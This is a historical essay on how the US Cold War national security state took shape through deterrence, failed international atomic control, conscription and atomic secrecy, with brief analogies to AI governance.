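# The Cold War national security state: what avoiding nuclear war did to political order, and whether surviving AI would cost the same

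## What it means for survival to shape political order

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on August 9, 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest arsenals, faced each other in the Cold War from about 1947 to 1991 without using one. Both states changed while avoiding nuclear war. The United States kept large armed forces in peacetime, created new intelligence agencies, passed secrecy laws that covered whole areas of physics and engineering, and gave the president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union already had a secret police and a censored press, and it added closed towns around its weapons laboratories.

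Historians disagree about how much of this was necessary for survival. The question is also relevant today because governments have begun to discuss other technologies in terms of survival. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, point to meetings at which Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, discussed existential risks with AI industry leaders.

### The basic terms

A national security state is the set of standing military, intelligence, secrecy and executive institutions that a country keeps in peacetime to meet a permanent threat. The National Security Act of 1947 gave the American one its legal form, creating the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and military policy. Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* traces its construction through fights over unifying the armed forces, putting science to military use, finding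 manpower and controlling the defense budget. Grossman (2002), in *The Early Cold War and American Political Development*, dates the main growth to 1947–1953. He argues that power moved to the president and to agencies well insulated from politics because nobody could settle whether the Cold War was a real war and Congress legislated in an atmosphere of emergency. Hogan stops well short of calling the outcome a "garrison state", Harold Lasswell's 1941 term for a society in which specialists on violence are the most powerful group. Grossman thinks Hogan's evidence shows something closer to a garrison state than Hogan admits.

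Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that the attacker cannot avoid. A first strike aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A second strike is the retaliation a country can still deliver after absorbing a first strike. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, said the United States had this second-strike capability: even after a Soviet surprise attack, it could launch a strike "fully capable of destroying the Soviet target system" (quoted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964).

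Retaliation must be assured because weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground deter nobody. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, worked this through against the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter imagined the ten bombers at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater itself, and put the chance of one surviving the attack on it at around one in a million. He listed six hurdles for any force that is meant to strike back:

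- operate stably in peacetime, within a feasible budget and without false alarms or accidents
- survive the enemy's attack
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel
- penetrate the enemy's air defenses
- destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

Much of the national security state corresponds to items on this list. Weapons that must survive a surprise attack need permanently operating warning systems and dispersed bases, and if a decision must come before the missiles land, someone needs the authority to make it quickly. Clearing one hurdle can also make another harder to clear. Wohlstetter warned that systems that survive by extreme decentralization of control raise the problem of accidents, and that over a long peacetime the accidents become a political problem.

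An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Cold War example is a large war between the superpowers. Deudney (2024) treats civilizational catastrophe as the consequence of nuclear war and extinction as a possibility. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, puts more weight on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and survivors might never rebuild. The second part of the definition matters here because it covers futures in which people survive but can no longer repair what went wrong, which later writers call "lock-in".

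Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of security scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that their 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde shifted attention from security issues to the speech acts that construct something as an existential threat. An audience must accept the claim, and in the definition that Stritzel (2007) quotes, the act succeeds when a political community comes to share the understanding. A securitized threat can still be real. Soviet bombers existed, and the American response to them harmed people who had no part in the conflict. *Greenland in Arctic Security*, by Jacobsen, Wæver and Gad, describes how establishing Thule Air Base broke with full Danish sovereignty over Greenland, and how forced relocation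 threatened the identity and household economy of the Inughuit, the hunters who lived there.

Attempts at securitization can also fail. Leading scientists and many politicians responded to the bomb by calling for international control of atomic energy, or even world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post summarizing the journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). The narrower claim that the Soviet Union threatened the United States and its allies took hold in Washington instead.

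In a ratchet, state powers grow during a crisis and shrink only partly afterwards. The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the idea from the two world wars and the Great Depression in his 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*, which Econlib summarizes. US military spending followed this pattern in the Korean War. It rose steeply from 1950, fell for two years after the 1953 armistice, then settled at nearly three times its late-1940s level.

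### Survival on what terms

Two futures in which people survive can still differ in who holds power, what citizens are allowed to know and what can be undone. People who choose how to avert a catastrophe therefore also partly determine what society is like afterward, whether or not they mean to.

Hogan's history, as Grossman reads it, shows American officials of the 1940s who agreed on containing the Soviet Union but argued hard over how to do it without undermining democratic values or driving the economy into a crisis. Their commitment to those values was uneven. Grossman also reviews Guy Oakes's study of civil defense, in which James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, and George Kennan, the diplomat who framed containment, regard the democratic public as weak-willed and ignorant.

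That attitude had practical effects at home, because deterrence is more credible if the population looks ready to bear a nuclear war. The Federal Civil Defense Administration, created in December 1950, set out to prepare people for one, and enlisted universities, broadcasters and the advertising industry to manage public fear. Grossman compares the result to a wartime propaganda campaign.

Secrecy limited what even expert citizens could judge. The physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate with wartime experience of military operations research, published a book on nuclear strategy in 1956. He thought it fairly safe to assume that the military was not hiding some device that would change the whole situation. A few pages later, he doubted a report that American designers could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. Wohlstetter pointed out two years later that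 such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, that this had been secret when Blackett wrote, and that it invalidated his calculations. Wohlstetter also believed that a totalitarian state could hide its forces far better than a democracy could. If he was right, democracies had a military reason to become more secretive.

Hobson and Corry worry that emergency measures taken in the name of human survival, while they may bring collective effort to bear on a global threat, may also erode normal politics and let a dominant group pursue its own interests while claiming to act for humanity. The same institution can have both effects at once.

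A strong reply to all such worries is that almost any political sacrifice is justified if it prevents a nuclear war, because a free society that perishes in one has preserved nothing. This argument justifies a particular sacrifice only if it made the society safer and a smaller sacrifice could not have made it equally safe. Both conditions need to be checked for each institution.

### Necessity, persistence, alternatives

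Most of this checking consists of asking whether the measure was needed to avoid war, whether it outlasted the danger, and whether a less harmful measure would have provided the same safety.

Necessity is the hardest to establish, because a measure can accompany survival without causing it. The nuclear peace coincided with early-warning radar, but also with loyalty oaths and backyard shelters. The Cold War happened only once, so we can't compare it with one in which the CIA didn't exist. Luck may also explain part of the record. Lewis-Jones, following the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, describes deterrence as a gamble. And a measure that officials adopted for safety could have raised the danger. Wohlstetter himself cautioned in a follow-up piece, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, that a force capable of blunting a poorly started attack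 might suggest an intent to strike first, unless its owner also had a very strong second-strike capability. About the best anyone can do is name the step by which a measure would have prevented war and look for evidence that the step occurred.

The answer also depends on which threat the measure was meant to address. According to *The American Conception of National Security* (2019), US military officers and civilian leaders did not think the Kremlin was preparing a deliberate attack. They understood that Stalin knew he was militarily weak and wanted to avoid conflict. They still felt threatened because of the lessons they had drawn from the Second World War and how they had come to define America's vital interests. A policy could be a reasonable response to that fear without being needed to stop an invasion, since Moscow was not planning one. But Stalin's caution in 1948 did not guarantee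 that his successors, who had hydrogen bombs and missiles, would also be cautious, and institutions take years to build.

Persistence is hard to measure because, although laws and budgets have dates, the danger has no clear end date. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, but most of its warheads remained. Lewis-Jones cites a recent American wargame of a conflict with China over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with casualties in the hundreds of millions. An agency that outlived the Soviet Union may therefore be a leftover, or it may be responding to a danger that continues.

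The choice of baseline also matters. Econlib's summary compares the government's power after a crisis with its power before. Higgs, in a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), compares it with the level it would have reached without the crisis. The second comparison is the right one for judging what a crisis did, because a government that was already growing would end up above its old level even without a ratchet. But it is much harder to make, because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise.

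Critics of the Cold War state can easily forget that an alternative requiring less sacrifice must also provide the same safety. It must also have been available to people at the time, given what they knew and given an adversary whose cooperation they could not command. Sacrifices also differ in kind, and a policy that saves money may reduce liberty.

### Peacetime conscription as a trial case

The United States drafted men from 1940, let the law lapse in March 1947, restored it in June 1948 and stopped drafting in 1973. Truman wanted to go further and give all young men military training. His proposal was one of the main prompts for debate about a garrison state, but Congress never put it into effect.

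The argument that the draft helped to avoid nuclear war rests mostly on Europe. Draftees, and volunteers who enlisted to escape the draft, filled American divisions in West Germany. With enough troops there, the Western allies could hope to meet a small Soviet attack without using nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders had less reason to expect a quick and easy victory. But the nuclear retaliatory force needed comparatively few people and relied heavily on volunteers. The draft also supplied men for Korea and Vietnam, wars that could themselves have escalated. The United States had no draft for about fifteen months before June 1948 or for the last eighteen years of the Cold War, and no nuclear war came in either period. This is limited evidence that the draft was unnecessary. The earlier gap is weak evidence because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until 1949. The later period suggests that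 the country could do without a draft by 1973, but doesn't show whether it could have done so in 1950.

The draft is evidence against the ratchet effect, in which emergency powers outlast the emergency, because the government ended the draft while the main danger remained. Part of it returned in 1980, when Jimmy Carter responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by restoring the requirement that young men register for a possible draft. That requirement outlasted the Soviet Union.

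The alternative was to pay volunteers. The United States has done so since 1973, and Britain, which called up its last conscripts in 1960, kept both its nuclear weapons and an army in Germany. Volunteers cost the government more per head because wages have to be high enough to attract them. Under a draft the government can pay less, and the conscripts bear the difference in lost earnings and lost freedom. Which system is "less costly" therefore depends on whether the conscripts' losses are counted. Britain also ended conscription partly by relying more on the threat of nuclear war. In its 1957 defense review, the government announced the end of national service and relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army.

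## The garrison state forecast and the failure of international control, 1941 to 1949

Lasswell published *The Garrison State* in January 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War and four years before Hiroshima. The bombers he had in mind carried ordinary explosives. He called his forecast a "developmental construct", meaning a disciplined guess about how a whole society might change. He contrasted this with extrapolation, which extends single curves, such as population or production, by a fixed rule. A construct also draws on such curves, but the researcher has to imagine how the parts would fit together, and then gives the result a rough probability alongside rival pictures. Lasswell thought the garrison state was probable but said it was not inevitable. He wanted scholars who valued democracy to work out early what might delay it or make it less harsh.

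### From air war to a military elite

Sociologists had long written about rule by soldiers. Lasswell wanted to picture military rule combined with modern industry, and he knew of no existing example.

His argument starts from the bomber, which exposes civilians to the danger that soldiers face at the front. He called this the "socialization of danger", and he expected civilian casualties to exceed military ones in some periods. Once everyone is a target, factory output and civilian morale matter as much to the war as the army does, and the people directing the fighting have to attend to all three. Officers therefore learn to run factories, manage staff and handle public relations, and they come to judge every social change by what it adds to fighting power.

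Lasswell also thought the businessman, his "specialist on bargaining", had failed to manage the economy. Business elites had let production swing between boom and slump because they refused the measures that would have steadied it. Military rulers, he expected, would be willing to take those measures. This half of the argument is weaker, since an elected government could also steady production, and Lasswell gave little reason to expect that soldiers would do it instead.

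In Lasswell's garrison state, propaganda would matter a great deal at first, because a discontented worker can easily sabotage an assembly line. Unemployment would disappear, partly because the state would redefine the word and partly because work would become a duty that people refused at the risk of death. Forced labor would fall mainly on unskilled workers and political suspects. Incomes would become somewhat more equal, since people who share the danger fight and work better if they also share some of the rewards. Plebiscites, which invite only unanimous approval, would replace elections, and rulers would go on praising "democracy" while holding all the power. They would use war scares to persuade people to go without consumer goods. The scares would lose their effect if they never led to fighting, and Lasswell expected the rulers to then want a real war.

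An observer could check the forecast against signs like these:

- Officers hold the highest posts and choose their own successors.
- Plebiscites replace contested elections, and the legislature disappears or meets briefly to ratify decisions.
- The government allows one party or none, and runs all economic, religious and cultural organizations itself.
- The law compels people to work.
- Rulers hold down civilian consumption and justify this with war scares.
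- Income differences narrow while power becomes more concentrated.

Some of these signs are weak evidence of a garrison state, since smaller income differences and full employment also occur in welfare states. The end of contested elections would be much stronger evidence, but the United States held its elections on schedule throughout the Cold War. Lasswell also described forces that could slow the process. Senior officers with high incomes would stand to lose from wartime income leveling and might prefer ceremonies to battles, and scientists would keep the regime from becoming as rigid as the military states of antiquity.

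He returned to the idea after the bomb. His book *National Security and Individual Freedom* (1950) held that Americans could still avoid a garrison state if civilians controlled the military, and if civil liberties were protected and information and the economy stayed free. In a 1962 essay, "The Garrison-State Hypothesis Today", he still took the possibility seriously. Atomic weapons had strengthened his first premise, since a single aircraft could now endanger a whole city.

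### Owning the dangerous part

If shared danger drives a society toward military rule, removing the danger is one way to stop the process. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate controls before an arms race began. By 1946 international control was official American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find it remarkable that the idea got so far. They attribute this to fear of atomic war, the recent experience of a terrible conventional war, and scientists who organized and lobbied hard.

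The most detailed plan came from five consultants to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled that they began with very different views and expected only to list some options. After about a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan.

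*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in the part reproduced by Atomic Archive, concluded that a treaty outlawing the bomb and relying on inspectors to check compliance held no promise. The same uranium and much of the same machinery can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess the purpose of legal plants.

The consultants proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own and run the dangerous activities. It would operate every uranium mine and refinery, make all fissionable material, and do its own research on explosives. Nations would keep the safe activities, such as power stations that burned fuel supplied by the Authority. Inspectors could then treat any national plant making fissionable material as a violation, whatever its owners said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that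 no state would be left far behind if the agreement collapsed.

The plan relied partly on "denaturing" to separate safe from dangerous work. The idea was that adding another isotope could make nuclear fuel unsuitable for bombs but still usable for power. Other scientists attacked this almost immediately, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that it never worked out. The plan was also politically weak because the United States could go on making bombs when the Authority opened, and Barnard and colleagues set no date for stopping. But the United States would still have given up some of its lead, since Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might take as much as a year off a capable rival's five-year program. The consultants admitted that control would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly, which they expected to disappear anyway (the passage is also available from Atomic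 Archive).

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. He kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role in mining and refining. His more important changes concerned punishment and timing.

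In the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto any penalty, so he asked them to give up the veto in atomic matters. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, which would leave too little time for a long debate. The United States would stop making bombs only after the control system was operating and the penalties were in place.

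One of the Authority's first tasks would be to gather complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch presented this as a survey of every country. Zaidi and Dafoe treat it as a one-sided demand on the Soviet Union, which would have to reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

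Wallace also thought the fight over the veto was pointless, as did Acheson, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Several delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, takes the clause more seriously. American officials knew about the Soviet atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew, so accepting the plan would have exposed him to Security Council action that he could not block.

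Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. His plan would ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed while relying on Soviet courts to punish violations there.

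Neither side moved much after that. The final vote, at the end of December 1946, was ten in favor, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the American plan as a dead letter by early 1947, but the commission kept meeting. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress, the commission's members admitted a stalemate in their third report, in May 1948, but the General Assembly pressed them to continue. The talks formally ended only in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

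### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were at work and removing one would probably not have saved the talks.

The strongest evidence that international control was unlikely to succeed concerns Stalin. After August 1945 he was fully committed to a Soviet bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up the project. Such late testimony deserves some caution, but it fits the Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. They show Stalin and Molotov following the talks closely without necessarily believing that agreement was possible or even desirable. Nobody offered Stalin a plan under which the Americans disarmed early, so his answer to one is unknown. His refusal to admit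 inspectors suggests that such a plan would have made little difference.

The American wish to keep the bomb was nearly as strong. The army was demobilizing quickly, and officials saw the bomb as the main counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected to stay ahead for decades. Some historians read his plan as a propaganda ploy from the start. That seems hard to prove, since a negotiator who wanted real safeguards might also have asked for penalties and early information.

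Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to aim in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a transparency-security trade-off and doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both sides. It was a deeper obstacle than mistrust, since arms control exists for governments that distrust each other and inspection is supposed to partly substitute for trust. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 made agreement harder, though historians disagree about how much it changed American policy.

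Secrecy narrowed the debate inside Washington. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. The scientists Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard expected it much sooner, but the project's security rules kept them from arguing the point openly. Few people could challenge Groves, since he was supposed to know the most. Even military planners were poorly informed. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven.

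Better information about the Soviet program might have made an agreement on international control look more urgent, since a four-year atomic monopoly is worth less than a twenty-year one. But Zaidi and Dafoe also think that a more alarming and better-informed view of the program would have made a preventive attack more likely, so less secrecy could have led to either a treaty or war.

Zaidi and Dafoe's study rests on a single case and mostly on American sources, as they acknowledge. It also leans heavily on one history, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and mistakenly has Truman, rather than Eisenhower, as president when the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953, saying that he considered a preventive strike afterward. "Overdetermined" may be too strong, because the causes were connected. Secrecy fed the confidence in a long monopoly, and that confidence made compromise look unnecessary.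 Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine international control succeeding if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two powers had been equally strong. Craig disagrees. He thinks neither government would have disarmed for anything weaker than a world government, because each needed a guarantee that the other could never cheat. He quotes the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, for whom even a 99 percent guarantee was not enough.

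So international control probably wasn't available in 1946 as an alternative to the arms race, at least while Stalin ruled. That doesn't justify every institution the United States built afterward. The country still had to decide how much secrecy deterrence needed, for example, and Congress settled part of that question separately in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946.

### What control would have cost

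International control would also have needed powerful institutions. Under Baruch's plan, the Authority's staff could enter any country and survey its uranium. They would license laboratories, and only they could lawfully study atomic explosives. National atomic agencies would take the Authority's orders where its work required. Baruch also suggested punishing individuals on the model of the Nuremberg trials.

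The consultants had tried to limit this intrusion. International ownership was meant to leave fewer legal plants to inspect, and they wanted research outside the dangerous field to stay as free as possible. Inspectors would still have had to search for hidden plants, and the search would have been hardest on closed societies. Soviet rulers feared that openness might undermine their regime, although a Soviet citizen might have welcomed that.

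Enforcement posed the larger danger. The great powers could have ignored an Authority that only reported violations, while one strong enough to coerce them would have been close to a world state. Craig sets out and then disputes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's objection that such a state might turn tyrannical, with no outside power to restrain it. The American national security state, by comparison, had foreign rivals and domestic elections to restrain it.

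Eliminating atomic weapons also would not have ended the military contest in Europe. Wu notes that the United States used its bomb as a substitute for large numbers of troops. Without the bomb, and with the Soviet army still in central Europe, Washington would have had to accept more risk there or keep many more men in uniform. A larger army would have required a longer and heavier draft and given officers a claim on more of the country's labor and industry.

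## Atomic secrecy, 1939 to 1995

Physicists began keeping atomic research secret several years before Congress required it. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, saw that this might start a chain reaction and that Germany might use it to build a bomb. From February 1939 he asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and its second paper, on April 22, showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later.

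Szilard had more success in 1940. He persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back a paper on graphite and Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back one on the idea of a plutonium bomb. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review fission papers before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later under their original dates, so that authors would keep the credit. The government took no part. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that an admiral at an April meeting had told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

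Germany's rejection of graphite is the best evidence that this censorship worked. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it as a moderator and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks their program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American results. But Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and Ord finds no sign that anyone in Germany noticed. A paper by Fermi would probably have attracted more attention, so the censorship may still have helped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) summarizes Katja Grace's study of Szilard, which credits him with limited or ambiguous success.

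### Need to know

Compartmentalization means giving each person only the secret information that their task requires. Quist traces it to the civilian scientists who ran the National Defense Research Committee from 1940. They wanted to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. Many people assumed instead that the army had invented compartmentalization, and scientists who worked on the bomb later complained about it. The committee's secretary later thought such rigid rules had been unnecessary, though they had probably made the services more willing to share information.

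General Leslie Groves enforced compartmentalization strictly in the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Alex Wellerstein, whose book *Restricted Data* is the main history of American nuclear secrecy, guesses that about 1 percent of them knew before Hiroshima that they were working on an atomic weapon. *Loose Talk* (Shapin 2021), a review of the book, describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer won an exception at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, for regular meetings where division heads discussed each other's problems. He thought the work would stall without these meetings. Elsewhere, compartmentalization caused a significant delay at least once.

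The project's leaders also kept the secret from their own government. They feared that politicians who learned of such an expensive gamble might cancel it. By Groves's count near the end of the war, officials had told seven members of Congress about the bomb. Roosevelt never told Harry Truman, his vice president. Stalin probably already knew about the bomb by July 1945, when Truman, by then president, hinted to him that he had a terrible new weapon.

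Groves expected scientists to talk once the war ended, so he commissioned a public history that would show them what they could safely discuss. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote it, and the government released it three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

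### Information that is secret from birth

Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, left basic science free and controlled only technical information. Congress found that line hard to draw, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for controlling everything. The law passed in August therefore defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and its use for power. Anyone who passed on this data to injure the United States or help a foreign country could face life in prison or death. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) also listed public welfare and world peace among the aims of atomic policy, but made them subject to the needs of defense.

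The modern American form of ordinary classification dates from a presidential order of March 1940, according to the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information. Under this system, information is classified only once an authorized official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Restricted Data needs no such decision, because information on the listed subjects is secret from the moment anyone produces it. Officials can only decide whether to release it. Lawyers and officials call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

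Information can also be Restricted Data even if the government doesn't own it. A physicist with no government job or contract who works out something new about bomb design has created Restricted Data. She may not share it with anyone who lacks a clearance, and in principle the government could forbid her to keep her own notes. Wellerstein told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that about three people had probably drafted and proofread this clause (D'Agostino 2021).

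Congress loosened the rules in 1954, when President Eisenhower wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations and friendly countries to share the technology. Under the 1946 law the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the army, could release data only if doing so would not harm national defense at all. After 1954 it could release data that posed no "undue risk". Congress also created a category that officials later named Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. It mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and soldiers with ordinary military clearances can see it.

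A clearance is an official finding that a person can have access to secrets without endangering the country. Full access to atomic secrets requires a "Q" clearance, and from the mid-1950s the commission also issued a more limited "L" clearance, mainly for people in industry. Holders still need a reason to see each document. A physicist who loses a Q clearance can't work on weapons or read the reports needed to advise the government on them. The officials who grant clearances therefore help decide whose advice the government hears.

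### What the spies took

By the time Congress passed the Act, the Soviet Union already had the main American bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had passed on detailed documents about the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, had supplied more. In 1944 the head of the Soviet program, Igor Kurchatov, noted that his latest batch of stolen documents was about 3,000 pages long. Few of the spies did it for money. Soviet recruiters had more success appealing to the good of the world, and the Soviet Union was an American ally until 1945.

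Most estimates are that espionage saved the Soviet Union between one and two years. Ord cites the historian Richard Rhodes's estimate of two years, which is based mainly on Soviet scientists learning in 1943, rather than in August 1945, that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without any spying. Wellerstein doubts that Soviet scientists simply followed Fuchs's documents as a blueprint. They used the documents to coordinate their research and check their results. Kurchatov thought that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, which is close to the lower estimate for all the espionage.

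Ord concludes that even a group with security as good as that of Los Alamos would probably lose its key ideas within two months to two years of each breakthrough. A summary of the British report of July 1941 that first showed a bomb to be practical reached Moscow in September, at the short end of this range. He argues that AI developers therefore can't count on a long lead at the end in which to do safety research. The main objection, which he raises himself, is that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a network of foreign communists. German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little, so wartime secrecy may have worked against the enemies it was meant for, even though it failed against an ally.

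Postwar secrecy did not obviously lengthen the United States' lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. That gap was at most three years, even though the law restricting atomic data had been in force since 1946. But Soviet laboratories were much stronger by then, and the gap might have been even shorter without the law.

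British police arrested Fuchs in 1950. He had passed British security checks, and many American politicians concluded that checks should be stricter. Secrecy also made it harder to catch spies. American codebreakers had been reading Soviet intelligence messages in a project called Venona, but prosecutors could not use the messages in court without exposing the project. According to Shapin, Truman did not know about Venona, while the Soviet government had learned of it from its own agents.

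### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. In 1947 the commission reviewed his past links with communists and let him keep his clearance. Two years later his committee advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it.

In 1953 William Borden, a former senior congressional aide on atomic matters, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Borden had himself caused a serious security breach earlier that year. To build his case, he had compiled a secret history of the hydrogen bomb and given extracts to the physicist John Wheeler to check, but Wheeler lost them on an overnight train and nobody ever found them. Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information while the commission, now chaired by Lewis Strauss, prepared charges. The charges repeated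 the old associations and added his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secret matters. The commission's lawyer had read FBI files that the defense could not see. The FBI had also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, a day before his consulting contract expired. Smyth, who wrote the 1945 history, cast the dissenting vote.

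The case against Oppenheimer had some basis in fact. He admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the commission had known about most of this in 1947, and if officials no longer wanted his advice, they could have stopped asking for it. Other scientists learned from the hearing that unwelcome advice on weapons policy might later count as evidence against them. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

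### The Progressive case

For three decades, the commission's main way of controlling what private citizens published was to ask. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. But asking for a cut suggested that the passage was accurate, so "no comment" became the commission's usual answer to private writing about the bomb.

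In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* refused to cooperate with the government over an article it planned to publish by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a journalist and activist with little training in physics. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes how he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the bomb's design. The government asked a federal court for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. It did not accuse Morland of stealing anything or of having had access to classified information. Its lawyers argued that facts from public sources could become secret when someone drew them together.

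The magazine replied that the Atomic Energy Act banned "communicating" Restricted Data but did not mention publishing it. It also argued that ordinary citizens had no way of knowing which facts the government had released. It cited a wartime case, *United States v. Heine*, in which an appeals court had overturned the espionage conviction of a man who used magazines, handbooks and other open sources to compile reports for Germany on American aircraft production.

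Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in March 1979. He said the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that he could not find in public, and that putting the material together had taken skill. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) notes that he never directly addressed whether information could be born secret, though he arguably accepted the idea. No higher court settled the question, because others published essentially the same information and the government dropped the case. Warren's order delayed the article by several months but did not keep the design secret. According to Quist, this is the only time the government has sued a private party who refused to keep Restricted Data secret. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and expect the constitutional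 test for prior restraint to be the main legal obstacle.

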